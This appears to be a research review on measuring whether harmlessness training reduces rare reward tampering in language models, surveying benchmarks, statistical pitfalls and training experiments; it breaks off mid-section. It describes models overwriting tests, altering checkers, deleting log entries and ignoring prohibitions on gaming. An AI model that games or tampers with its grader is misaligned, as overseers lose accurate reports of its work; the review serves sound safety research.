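# Measuring whether harmlessness training reduces rare reward tampering

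## What is being measured and why it is hard

Reward tampering occurs when an AI system alters the process that scores its work, so that the score rises without the work improving. It can arise wherever developers train a system by reinforcement learning, which they now use on most large language models. Developers also give those models harmlessness training, which rewards them for declining harmful requests and behaving decently. It would be useful to know whether this training also makes tampering less common. This is hard to measure because a model may tamper in fewer than one run in a hundred, and at such rates a real effect can look much like no effect.

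### Reward, graders and harmlessness training

In reinforcement learning, a system takes actions and receives a number, the reward, for how well it did. Training then adjusts the system to make highly rewarded actions more likely. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "reward process" for everything that produces this number: a program that computes it, a mechanism that gives the program information about the world, and sometimes a channel through which a user can correct the program.

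The part that computes a language model's score is usually called the grader. It may be a set of tests that run the model's code, a second language model that reads an answer and marks it, or a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of replies to predict which reply they would prefer. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) describes the standard recipe for learning from human feedback, in which developers first train the language model on example replies, then build the reward model, then train the language model against it while limiting how far it may drift. Any grader measures a stand-in for what the designer wants. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish the observed reward, which the system receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer had in mind.

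Harmlessness training uses the same method, and its data are mostly conversations. A user asks for help with something dangerous or cruel, the model replies, and the grader favours a decent refusal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the harmlessness environments Anthropic used to train its Claude 4 models were chats in which the model had no tools to call. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that most earlier work on safety and later training also stays within chat and defines safety as not complying with harmful requests. A model that is fixing a program is in a different position, since it has access to the files and perhaps the tests, and nobody has asked it for anything harmful.

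### Ordinary gaming and tampering

Reward hacking, or gaming, means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored, against the designer's intent. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over, which put the bottom face on top, and collected the reward. The grader worked as built, but its designers had written the wrong rule.

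In reward tampering, a system alters the grader, or the reward or record that produces the score. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, so each diamond in the area should earn +1 and each rock −1. But these two values are stored on tiles in the grid, and the agent can flip a value by stepping on its tile. An agent that maximises its observed reward will set both values to +1 and then push in every rock and diamond it can. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it receives 3, although the reward the designer intended is −1.

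Researchers draw the boundary between tampering and gaming in different places. Everitt and colleagues define tampering to exclude gaming, while Krakovna and colleagues list tampering among the problems one must solve to deal with gaming. It is convenient to treat tampering as the severe form of gaming and call the rest ordinary gaming, provided the two are counted separately. Ulurmak and Kurban warn against pooling different kinds of reward hacking into one rate. Suppose a model games 20% of its tasks in ordinary ways and tampers in 0.5%. Training that halves the ordinary gaming but doesn't change the tampering would lower the pooled rate from 20.5% to 10.5%, so it would appear to have reduced both.

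### The 2024 result and how good the evidence is

The question about harmlessness training comes from one result in a 2024 experiment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reports that models in the experiment tampered with their reward less than one percent of the time in held-out environments, which were absent from their training, and that harmlessness training did not eliminate the behaviour.

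They reviewed 19 studies to assess how well each supports the claim that AI systems have some property relevant to loss of control, such as reward hacking. Three of the reviewers independently scored every study on whether it measures what it claims to measure (construct validity), whether it covers the whole property (content validity) and whether its findings carry over to real use (external validity). All three rated the 2024 experiment "proceed with caution" on every criterion. Under the review's rules, its evidence is therefore "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability.

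The models had gone through an artificial curriculum of increasingly gameable tasks, and ordinary training may never produce such a sequence. The tampering rates were low. The review found only one other study of reward hacking to compare with the experiment, and that study measured gaming by reasoning models, which is related but distinct. Uuk and colleagues conclude that models evidently can behave this way, but that it remains open whether they would under natural conditions. With a stricter scorer, the rating of the evidence on reward hacking drops to "speculative".

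The nine scores match, but "proceed with caution" made up 78.7% of all the individual scores in the review, so their agreement mostly indicates that the experiment has the usual weaknesses of its field. A larger limitation here is that the reviewers graded the claim that models hack their rewards. They did not separately grade the comparison between models with and without harmlessness training, so the "weakly plausible" verdict does not cover whether that training works.

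### Three hypotheses about what the training teaches

If harmlessness training makes a model refuse dangerous requests, at least three accounts could explain what the model has learned, and they have different implications for reward tampering.

On the *general disposition* account, the model has acquired something like decency or honesty, which covers tampering even though no training example mentioned it. On the *context-bound conduct* account, the model has learned how to behave in situations that resemble its training chats, and a coding task with tools does not resemble them. On the *refusal of harm* account, the model has learned to refuse harm across settings, but it does not represent gaming a score as harmful. This last account is plausible because gaming a score can hurt nobody, as when a robot flips a Lego block instead of stacking it.

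| Account | Harmful requests | Ordinary gaming | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| General disposition | Model accepts fewer, in chat and in work with tools | Falls, even on tasks unlike the training data | Falls |
| Context-bound conduct | Model accepts fewer in chat; little change elsewhere | Falls only on tasks that resemble the training data | Little or no change in work with tools |
| Refusal of harm | Model accepts fewer wherever the harm is plain | Little or no change | Little or no change, unless the model counts tampering as harm |

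Two of the accounts, context-bound conduct and refusal of harm, predict that harmlessness training will not change how often a model tampers when it works with tools. An experiment that measures only tampering and finds no change therefore cannot distinguish between them. Adding some plainly harmful requests to the same kind of work would help. If the model refuses those requests but still tampers, its training has carried over to the new setting, but the model has not applied it to the grader.

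There is some evidence for each account, but none of it is decisive. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude models on honeypots, staged scenarios that give a model a tempting chance to misbehave. Training on scenarios much like the test improved the test score without reducing misalignment on held-out audits, as we would expect if the model's good conduct were bound to context. They also trained a model on conversations in which it gives careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. These 3 million tokens of text improved the honeypot score as much as a set of honeypot-like examples 28 times the size, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. So chat data can improve conduct more generally, at least when the data teach reasons along with conduct. However, the honeypots concerned blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, which are all plainly wrong,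 so a model that had learned only to refuse harm could pass them.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) gave a model separate rules against causing harm and against gaming evaluations. The trained models refused plainly worded harmful requests but still learned to game coding tasks once training rewarded it.

Other evidence comes from models' internal activity. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small language models coding problems and write access to the code that tested their answers. No prompt suggested using the access, but both models learned to overwrite the tests, which is tampering in the sense used above. Wu and Tang then took pairs of everyday sentences that differed in a single idea, such as taking an illegitimate shortcut, and computed the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two halves of each pair.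 They used this difference as a "direction" for the idea and scored every coding run along it. On the shortcut direction, a randomly chosen tampering run outscored a randomly chosen other run about 97% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. For irrelevant traits such as wordiness, the figure was 51 to 57%. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated followed the tampering less consistently than the shortcut direction did.

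That is consistent with a model treating tampering as a shortcut rather than as wrongdoing. It does not establish this, because Wu and Tang did not extract a direction for harm, and the two models, at 3 and 4 billion parameters, are far smaller than the ones people worry about.

The refusal account may also be too simple. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that a model's judgement that an instruction is harmful and its decision to refuse show up at different positions in the text it processes. Removing the formatting markers that follow the user's instruction cut one Llama 3 model's refusals of harmful instructions from 96% to 58.9%. If a model can recognise harm without refusing, it could in principle register tampering as harmful and go ahead anyway, because its training had taught it to refuse only requests from users.

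An ordinary safety benchmark may not be an adequate substitute for a tampering test. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models in three environments where a model could raise its reward by giving some users harmful or flattering answers. Scores on a benchmark of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) had almost no relation to how much a model later exploited those users, with rank correlations of −0.09, 0.07 and 0.21. Eleven models are too few to rule out a moderate relation, and the exploitation was not tampering. Still, a model's good record on harmful requests is weak evidence that it will behave well in other ways.

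### The quantity to estimate

The ideal comparison is between two models trained alike except that only one (the safety-trained arm) receives the safety training under study, while the other (the comparison arm) does not. In the experiments by Eshuijs and colleagues, larger models exploited users less in one environment (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size) and more in the two others (0.81 and 0.72). If the two models also differed in size, that difference alone could make the safety-trained model look better or worse.

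Each arm's tampering rate is the number of runs with tampering divided by the number of opportunities, which are runs in which tampering was possible and the model was able to do it. Suppose each arm gets 1,000 runs, and the comparison arm tampers in 7 and the safety-trained arm in 5, but tool failures ended 300 of the safety-trained arm's runs before it could reach the grader. The safety-trained arm's rate is then 5 in 700, or 0.71%, against 0.70% for the comparison arm. Dividing by all 1,000 runs would instead give 0.50%, which would look like a modest improvement.

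Let *b* be the tampering rate in the comparison arm (the base rate) and *s* the rate in the safety-trained arm. The training's effect can be measured as the difference, *b* − *s*, or the ratio, *s* / *b*. If *b* is 0.8% and *s* is 0.4%, the difference is 0.4 percentage points, or four fewer cases of tampering per thousand opportunities, and the ratio is one half. The difference better measures how much tampering the training prevents. The ratio is a more natural measure of how strongly the training acts, but it is unstable when *b* is tiny and undefined when *b* is zero.

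A ratio on its own can mislead. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a comparison of two sibling models from DeepSeek, in which the one with additional reinforcement learning exploited its tasks 13.9% of the time and the other 0.6%. They insist that anyone who reports such a ratio, here about 23, also report the two absolute rates. They also ask for the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and a check on whether the behaviour persists once someone closes the loophole.

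Even a carefully measured *b* applies only to the set of tasks it was measured on. In Wu and Tang's experiment, overwriting the tests came to dominate on medium and hard problems. When they switched to easy and medium problems, one of the two models kept solving them honestly and never returned to tampering, although it had the same access. The timing of the measurement also matters. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes the exploits a model learns while training rewards them from the gaming it does later, in use. A rate counted during training that rewards tampering partly reflects how fast the model learns. For this comparison, both arms should face the same held-out tasks after training has finished.

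### "Did not eliminate" and "did not reduce"

In these terms, elimination means that *s* is zero, and reduction means that *s* is smaller than *b*. A single confirmed case of tampering in the safety-trained arm refutes elimination but not reduction. If the comparison arm tampers in 8 of 1,000 opportunities and the safety-trained arm in 4 of 1,000, the training has not eliminated tampering. It may have halved the rate, or it may have had no effect, since chance can easily produce counts of 8 and 4 from two arms with the same true rate.

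Showing that harmlessness training did not reduce tampering requires measuring the tampering rates with and without it, precisely enough to rule out any worthwhile reduction. A finding of "no significant difference" is not sufficient, because a small experiment will produce that result whether or not the training works.

Eshuijs and colleagues summarise the 2024 experiment by writing that standard safety training methods "fail to prevent" tampering. The phrase is accurate if it means that some tampering remained, but a reader could also take it to mean the stronger claim, that the training had no effect. The result, as Uuk and colleagues report it, establishes only that *s* was above zero.

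## Gaming tests unlike the safety data

Even if a task was not in a model's safety training, it can resemble that training so closely that a good score means little, as with Kutasov and colleagues' honeypots. A test of whether harmlessness training reduces gaming should differ from the safety data in topic, format, type of exploit and the moral cues in its wording.

### What has to differ

Changing only the topic of a gaming test does little to make it unlike the safety data. If the safety data are chats in which users ask for something dangerous, a chat about a different danger still has a user, a bad request and an obvious way to decline. Changing the format, for example to a coding task with files and tools, reduces the resemblance more, because any misconduct is then in how the model does the task.

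The type of exploit matters because both gaming and its remedies spread from one type to another. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game its reward through flattery also raised its rate of gaming in code, from 4.2% to 28.3%. A countermeasure developed on flattery carried over only weakly, lowering gaming in code from 61.3% to 48.2%. If safety data penalise flattery, a flattery test will probably overstate how much the training reduces gaming in code.

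Moral cues are the hardest to remove. Suppose a model that manages flats can raise its score only by forging an eviction notice. A safety-trained model will probably decline, but it would also have declined with no score at stake. The test measures refusal, which the model learned from its training chats. Khursheed and colleagues' models combined such refusals with gaming, so declining to forge the notice is weak evidence about whether a model would take a shortcut that hurts nobody. Running the same scenario without the score is a useful check. If the model declines equally often, the scenario is measuring refusal.

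A held-out gaming test that is unlike the safety data still needs a score that the model can recognise and some way to raise it improperly. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Anthropic model on 80 production environments they knew were exploitable. The model was willing to tamper with its own reward function, but it appeared aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader or no way to benefit from misconduct.

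### Three benchmarks

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes 103 short programming problems from one established benchmark and 349 repairs to real software projects from another, and alters the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, a single expected answer is wrong. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different answers to the same input. The model can read and edit the tests, but its instructions forbid editing them and tell it to prioritize the written specification. No solution that follows these instructions can pass, so the pass rate measures how often the model cheats without anyone having to judge its intentions.

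The rates depend heavily on the set-up. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off software repairs but on only 2.9% of the one-off short problems. On the conflicting short problems, changing the prompt from loose to strict cut its rate from 92% to 1%. The loosest prompt included instructions to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which is impossible when the two disagree, so some of that 92% may come from the model following the instruction to pass the tests. The strictest included an instruction to stop and explain any flawed test. Giving GPT-5 a way to hand a flawed task to a human also lowered its rate on conflicting software repairs, from 54% to 9%. A comparison of two arms has to use the same tasks, prompts and hand-off option in both, and should preferably include more than one prompt.

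Editing the tests is tampering, while writing code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer is ordinary gaming. Zhong and colleagues had another model sort the successful cheats on the conflicting software repairs by method. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in over 79% of their cheating runs, while GPT-5 and o3 spread their cheating over four methods. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 cheated at similar overall rates, 50% and 54%, so comparing only those rates would miss a large difference in tampering.

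These tampering rates are high, presumably because the model can see the tests and can't pass them honestly. Comparing two arms on ImpossibleBench should therefore take relatively few runs, though a difference found there may not extend to a grader that the model has to find. The benchmark also has a setting in which the model can read the tests but not change them. This blocks tampering but leaves other exploits open, so running both settings would show whether a model that can't tamper uses those exploits instead.

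School of Reward Hacks is further from software work. *RH-Detect* (2026), which combines several collections of gaming examples, describes it as short, self-contained language and coding tasks whose prompts state an exploitable metric. A task might ask for a clear summary and mention that the score depends on how many keywords appear. A reply that stuffs in keywords at the expense of clarity games the metric. The stakes are low and the tasks aren't confined to code, so the collection is good for testing whether a model also avoids gaming that hurts nobody. But such a reply doesn't alter the grader, so these tasks can measure ordinary gaming and not tampering. Their format is also close to that of the safety chats.

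School of Reward Hacks is also used as training data. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, notes that fine-tuning on such low-stakes examples led models to game in new settings and sometimes to behave harmfully in unrelated ones. Anyone using the collection as a test should check that neither arm has trained on it. ImpossibleBench needs the same check, since *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a training environment built from it to teach a model to game.

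Thaman's own benchmark gives models longer tasks, such as cleaning a data set and training a predictor on it, or tracing a fault through service logs. Each task has an honest solution. The system prompt doesn't mention evaluation or oversight, and the shortcuts are ones a model might come across while working. A grader outside the model's workspace recomputes the answer. A separate check applies fixed rules to the log of commands and file accesses and assigns any exploit to one of six categories, including tampering. A run can therefore count as both correct and exploitative.

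Across 13 models, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Tampering made up 19% of exploits, although the paper is inconsistent about whether that makes it the second or third most common category. Combined with the average exploit rate of 6.5%, this share suggests that the models tampered in very roughly 1.2% of runs, which is much closer to the rates at issue here than anything in ImpossibleBench. A score of zero on this benchmark is weak evidence that a model doesn't tamper. For the two models with no recorded exploits, Thaman's 95% confidence intervals extend up to 1.3%, so either could be tampering at the rate one wants to detect.

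| Benchmark | Task | What counts as gaming | What it can show about tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench | Coding with tests that contradict the instructions | Any pass | Frequent, if one separates edited tests from other cheats |
| School of Reward Hacks | Short writing and coding tasks with a stated metric | A reply that serves the metric at the expense of the task | Nothing directly |
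| Reward Hacking Benchmark | Multi-step work with tools and an honest solution | Logged actions in six categories | Tampering as its own category, but with few cases per model |

Harder tasks probably increase gaming when an honest solution exists, because that solution takes more work and the shortcut becomes more attractive. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks without changing the available exploits, and exploit rates rose for all 13 models. The two Claude models that had scored zero reached 1.8% and 1.2%, though neither increase is statistically significant alone. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tests models in text-based games, also reports more gaming on harder tasks for most models. Zhong and colleagues found the reverse on ImpossibleBench, where models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks. The likely reason is that no ImpossibleBench task has an honest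 solution, so a harder task only makes cheating more laborious.

In a comparison of two arms, if harmlessness training slightly damages the model's coding, honest work becomes harder for that model and it may game more often, even if its disposition hasn't changed. On ImpossibleBench, the same damage could lower the cheating rate, because some cheats take skill.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller environment that distinguishes tampering exactly from lesser gaming. It gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the code that checks the answer in another. Because the true answer is easy to compute, a run counts as gaming whenever the checker passes and the arithmetic is wrong. After reinforcement learning, one 7-billion-parameter model gamed 96.3% of its puzzles, essentially always by altering the checker. A 3-billion-parameter model gamed 60.7%,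 altering the puzzle and never the checker. The larger model had first trained on examples from another model, about 1.2% of which contained gaming. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that these gaming examples taught it a particular method as well as a readiness to cheat.

### Varying the harm, and removing the opportunity

Tasks from a supervised fine-tuning study of GPT-4.1 could be used to vary the moral cues while keeping the format constant. The researchers had a language model write 8,993 tasks. Each is a single prompt that describes a job, explains how the reward is calculated and lists the available commands, and a model responds with all the commands to run. The exploits have five levels of harm, ranging from minor acts, such as sending some phone users an unauthorised notification, to severe and often irreversible harm, up to killing people.

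The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on roughly 750 low-harm tasks, each paired with the highest-reward reply, which gamed the task wherever that was possible. They then tested it on serious-harm tasks that also required avoiding detection, and successful gaming rose from 28% to 78%. In a second experiment, the training tasks had no oversight, yet gaming on tasks that required evading oversight still rose from 23% to 50%. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, showed a weaker version of the first effect and almost none of the second.

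So practice in petty gaming carried over to serious gaming. We can't tell from this result whether safety training carries over in the opposite direction, from serious harm to petty gaming, but running a safety-trained arm and a comparison arm on every level of the same tasks could help answer that. If safety training produces a general disposition to behave well, it should reduce gaming at every level. If the model has only learned to refuse harm, the arms should differ on the most serious tasks and become more alike as the tasks become pettier.

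The tasks would need editing first. Every prompt states that the exploit is unethical and forbidden. This keeps the model from reading the task as an invitation to game, but it also gives the model the cue that harmlessness training teaches it to act on. The harm scale is also narrower than its labels suggest. Human raters gave the "very minor" tasks an average harm score of 2.2 out of 5 and the "very serious" ones 4.1, so even the lowest level involves some harm.

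The study also makes a useful comparison between hackable tasks, in which gaming earns more reward than honest work, and matched non-hackable versions. A language model created these versions by making the smallest edit that would remove the advantage of gaming, either by having the oversight catch every exploit or by having honest work earn at least as much. The comparison distinguishes a model that games when doing so is rewarded from one that misbehaves regardless. If misconduct is equally common on both versions, the tested model probably isn't responding to the reward.

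Twins also reveal when a safety-trained model has only become less active. Suppose the comparison arm games 20% of hackable tasks and does the best honest work on 90% of the twins, while the safety-trained arm games 10% of hackable tasks and does the best honest work on 45% of the twins. Both rates have halved, so the safety-trained arm may simply be refusing or failing half its tasks. That explanation would be much less plausible if it had stayed at 90% on the twins.

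How well this works depends on whether the non-hackable twins work as intended. Independent contractors checked 50 tasks and found that 22 of 25 hackable tasks (88%) worked as intended, against 16 of 25 non-hackable ones (64%). With so few checked, the true figure for the non-hackable tasks could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. Faulty hackable tasks are less of a problem when comparing arms. If 12% of them offer no working exploit, both arms' rates shrink by 12%, which doesn't change the ratio and slightly reduces the difference. Faulty twins are worse, because a twin that still rewards gaming can make a selective gamer look like an indiscriminate one. The edits may also have left differences in wording that a fine-tuned model could learn to use instead of reasoning about the reward.

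Single-turn, synthetic tasks have other limits. The prompt fully explains the reward and says that the model is undergoing reinforcement learning. Much of the other text relates to the exploit, so a model may treat the opportunity as a hint about how the story should go, or recognise that it is being tested. With only one turn, it can't look around, try something and react to the result. The serious-harm tasks are also only partly new, since they share the structure and origin of the training tasks.

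The 78% is not a tampering rate either, because the study counts each successful run once without separating tampering from ordinary gaming. In one scenario, a drone inspecting a burnt warehouse earns points for each hot spot it records, and it can start fires and delete the evidence from its log. Starting a fire is ordinary gaming, but deleting the log entry is tampering because the log determines whether the drone loses points.

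### Gaming that spreads unevenly

Software environments include the part that single-turn tasks leave out. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on varied coding environments with exploitable graders, without telling them what the exploits were. Both models learned to game the graders, and afterwards they gamed more than the original models on held-out tests, including ImpossibleBench and School of Reward Hacks.

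The trained models did most of their gaming where the test resembled the training environments or the scoring was easy to guess. In other environments, which the researchers had expected them to exploit every time, they often stopped after trying their first idea or misjudged what would earn reward. In one maze task, the model could have found the file containing the reward function, but it rarely looked. The few times it did look, it gamed the task successfully.

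The researchers' best guess is that the models had learned a collection of tricks and some readiness to use them, but not a general drive to maximise reward. They acknowledge other explanations, including too little training and a mild penalty on long outputs that may have discouraged exploring. The maze could mislead anyone testing safety training, because a low gaming rate there would have looked like restraint even though the models had just learned to cheat during training.

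Partway through training, Redwood also added prompts that forbade gaming in the strongest terms. Gaming fell at first but soon recovered, and the models' reasoning never mentioned the prohibition. Prohibitions worked better in two studies that tested models after training had finished. Strict prompts had a large effect in ImpossibleBench, and instructions to obey the rules reduced gaming without ending it in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. Redwood's training, by contrast, kept rewarding the conduct that the prompt forbade, so the models had every incentive to learn to ignore it. A prohibition can therefore reduce gaming during a test but fail to stop training from reinforcing it.

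### Ability and inclination

The tampering rate that Uuk and colleagues report for the 2024 experiment could be low because models rarely find the file that sets their reward, or because they rarely tamper after finding it. If *d* is the share of runs in which the model finds the file, and *t* is the share of those runs in which it then tampers, the overall rate is *d* × *t*. For example, if the model finds the file in 1% of runs and tampers in 10% of those, the rate is 0.1%, or 10 in 10,000 runs.

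Safety training could halve that rate by halving either factor. If it halves *t*, the model is less inclined to tamper when it gets the chance. If it halves *d*, the model may only be opening fewer files, and the improvement could disappear on tasks that require it to read them. Ulurmak and Kurban ask that any report of gaming state what opportunity the model had to inspect the tests or scoring code. For rare tampering, readers would also want to know how often the model used that opportunity.

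Logging discoveries is worthwhile, but comparing *t* between the arms can mislead, because a model may look for the file in order to tamper. Suppose that in 10,000 runs the model in the comparison arm finds the file 100 times, 90 by accident and 10 on purpose, and tampers only in those 10. Suppose also that safety training makes the model tidier, so that it finds the file by accident only 10 times but still finds it on purpose 10 times and tampers in those cases. Then *t* rises from 10% to 50%, though the model tampers just as often. The overall tampering rate should remain the main result, and *d* and *t* can help explain it.

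Researchers can measure *t* more cleanly by putting the file where models in both arms are almost certain to find it, for instance in a folder the task requires them to read. If *t* stays at 10%, 1,000 runs will then yield about 100 cases of tampering, compared with one in the original design. However, pointing a model at the file may change what it does next, so the result describes a somewhat different situation.

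Even a model that finds the file and is inclined to tamper may not manage it. Researchers can check for this by adding a run in which they explicitly ask the model to game the task. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, did this with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. It fine-tuned models on examples of 13 types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded about 35% of the time, so they were about equally able to game the problems. GPT-OSS 20B was far more inclined to, since it still exploited about 25% of cases when not asked, while Qwen exploited less than 5%.

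EleutherAI had earlier found that Qwen models learned to game very slowly under reinforcement learning unless explicitly told to look for exploits. Without the runs that asked for exploits, this could easily have been mistaken for a lack of skill. The problems also come with a secure grader alongside the exploitable ones, which serves much the same purpose as a non-hackable twin. A solution that passes the exploitable grader but fails the secure one is suspect, but it isn't always a hack. Some of EleutherAI's early "hacks" were real attempts at the problem with bugs that the thin tests had missed.

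When models are asked to look for exploits, the results are harder to interpret if one arm has learned to refuse. If the safety-trained model declines, its low score doesn't measure its skill. Presenting the request as an authorised check of the grader should help, and refusals should be counted separately. If the arms then do equally well when asked but differ when not asked, the training has probably changed the model's inclination to exploit the grader. If the safety-trained arm does worse in both conditions, at least some of the apparent benefit may be lost ability.

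Other evidence also suggests that models' ability to game tests can differ from their tendency to do so. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses direct questions to measure models' knowledge of their evaluator, then compares that knowledge with how often they exploit the evaluator. Training on instructions and human feedback appeared to increase the knowledge, while safety behaviour partly kept it from leading to gaming. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had little of the knowledge and gamed in only 8% of cases, so a small model's low rate may reflect a lack of knowledge rather than good conduct. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every frontier model it examined tried to cheat on some cybersecurity tasks, with no clear trend by capability. It infers that the details of training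 matter a great deal.

Researchers can measure a model's inclination to game without using an exploit. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain coding style and another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite; in the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. If each copy writes code in the style its documents say the grader prefers, the model is acting on what it believes the grader rewards. For Redwood's gaming version of gpt-oss-120b, the gap between the copies was 86 percentage points on one style feature, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Kimi K2.5 shifted far less, which fits Redwood's impression that it had taken to gaming less strongly.

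Using this method on a safety-trained arm and a comparison arm would show whether harmlessness training makes a model less sensitive to its grader, without waiting for the model to find a flaw. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can seek reward without gaming, and can game out of habit without reasoning about reward. Choosing a grader's preferred coding style is also very different from rewriting the grader, so even if harmlessness training narrowed the gap, tampering itself would still need to be measured.

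## Experiments that add safety training to a model learning to game

A benchmark can show how often a finished model games, but measuring the effect of harmlessness training requires a training experiment. Several such experiments also reward the model for gaming, because otherwise it may game so rarely that harmlessness training has little to reduce.

### The arms such an experiment needs

Suppose a laboratory uses reinforcement learning on coding tasks with flawed graders, and the model learns to game 40% of held-out tasks. A second copy gets the same training plus harmlessness training, and it games 30%. The harmlessness training may have made the model less willing to game tasks. It may also have taken up steps that would have gone to the exploitable tasks, leaving the model with less practice at gaming. A placebo arm, which gets the same amount of neutral training instead, helps distinguish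 these effects. If it games 34% of the tasks, harmlessness training accounts for only four points of the ten-point drop.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) used a strict placebo. Both arms had the same conversations, but one rewarded traits such as honesty and caution, while the other rewarded general helpfulness. If the placebo uses neutral documents, they should not mention gaming, because Anthropic found that training on documents that discuss Claude's tendency to hack its reward, without demonstrating it, can raise or lower how often the model hacks its reward.

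If harmlessness training makes no difference, the reason may be that no training would have reduced gaming in that setup. A positive control tests this with training aimed directly at gaming, such as a penalty whenever a monitor catches the model. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* provides three environments for studying such penalties, including one in which a small model overwrites its tests. Another possible control is a regulariser, a term that restrains how training changes the model. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a coding model gamed 49.8% of tasks after ordinary reinforcement learning, but almost none when the researchers added a regulariser. If a control like these reduces gaming, the experiment can detect an effect, which makes a null result for harmlessness training more informative.

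Researchers also need to check that the safety-trained arm refuses harmful requests, because otherwise a finding of no effect may only mean that the safety training failed. To measure how learning to game affects a model's wider conduct, they need an arm trained on the same tasks with the loopholes closed. *Shallow Beliefs* included one, with four or five training runs in most conditions. Golechha, Black and Bloom found in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that one such no-exploit model drifted slightly towards misalignment, so if they had compared the gaming model only with the original model, they would have wrongly attributed some of the drift to gaming.

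| Arm or check | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Gaming training plus neutral training (placebo) | Any extra training would have lowered gaming |
| Gaming training plus training against gaming (positive control) | No training could have lowered gaming, or the test could not register it |
| Harmful requests put to the safety-trained arm | The harmlessness training failed to take hold |
| The same tasks with the loopholes closed | Reinforcement learning alone changed the model's conduct |

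### Before, during or after

If harmlessness training comes before the gaming training, the experiment tests whether a well-behaved model resists learning to game. The model can resist by never trying to game, because in most current reinforcement learning a model learns only from its own attempts. Eshuijs and colleagues argue that a model's initial good conduct therefore limits what it can discover.

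How much safety training helps depends on how common the gaming was initially. In the experiment by Khursheed and colleagues, the gaming training ran for 50 steps of 40 tasks, with eight attempts at each task, for a total of 16,000 attempts. If reinforcement didn't change the rate, a model that games one attempt in 100 would do so about 160 times, and one that games a tenth as often would still do so 16 times, which is enough to learn from. If the first model games only one attempt in 10,000, it will find the exploit once or twice, and the second will probably never find it.

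Once a model has found an exploit, its earlier training may stop guiding its behavior. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports that small amounts of conflicting later data can override motivations a model learned earlier, although most conditions in that study had only one run. Early results in *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* are more encouraging: giving a model an additional, easily satisfied desire to score well on the current task reduced gaming at test time, even when reinforcement learning had rewarded gaming.

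When harmlessness training is mixed into the training that teaches gaming, the two rewards apply to different tasks, so a model can earn both by behaving well in chats and gaming its coding tasks. Gaming will fall only if the model applies what it learns in chats to code.

Harmlessness training given after a model has learned to game has to remove an existing habit. This order favours the safety training because gaming is no longer rewarded. It also makes the placebo more important, since any further training may weaken the habit. A low rate of gaming at the end wouldn't show that the same training could have prevented the habit.

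### Training a model on a constitution

Khursheed and colleagues tested the first two orders on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They wrote a short constitution with five rules. The model must never game an evaluation, must be honest, must not help anyone cause serious harm, must favour America, and must prefer six listed cheeses to six others. The original model has neither of the last two preferences, so the trained model's choices of cheese and company show whether it has absorbed the constitution.

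The rule against gaming forbids exploiting loopholes and manipulating any evaluation mechanism the model can influence, which covers tampering. Three versions of the constitution gave different reasons for the rules. The "bare rules" version gave none, the "assigned rules" version told the model to obey because the constitution required it, and the "value-grounded rules" version derived the other four rules from loyalty to America.

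This character training had three stages. The model first trained on 25 million tokens of synthetic documents about an assistant that follows the rules. It then trained on 5,104 questions and answers, 2,052 about the constitution and the rest on mathematics and coding problems. The original gpt-oss-20b had written these answers with the constitution in its context, and the researchers removed the constitution before training on them. The last stage was 60 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a Claude model rewarded answers that helped the user and broke no rule.

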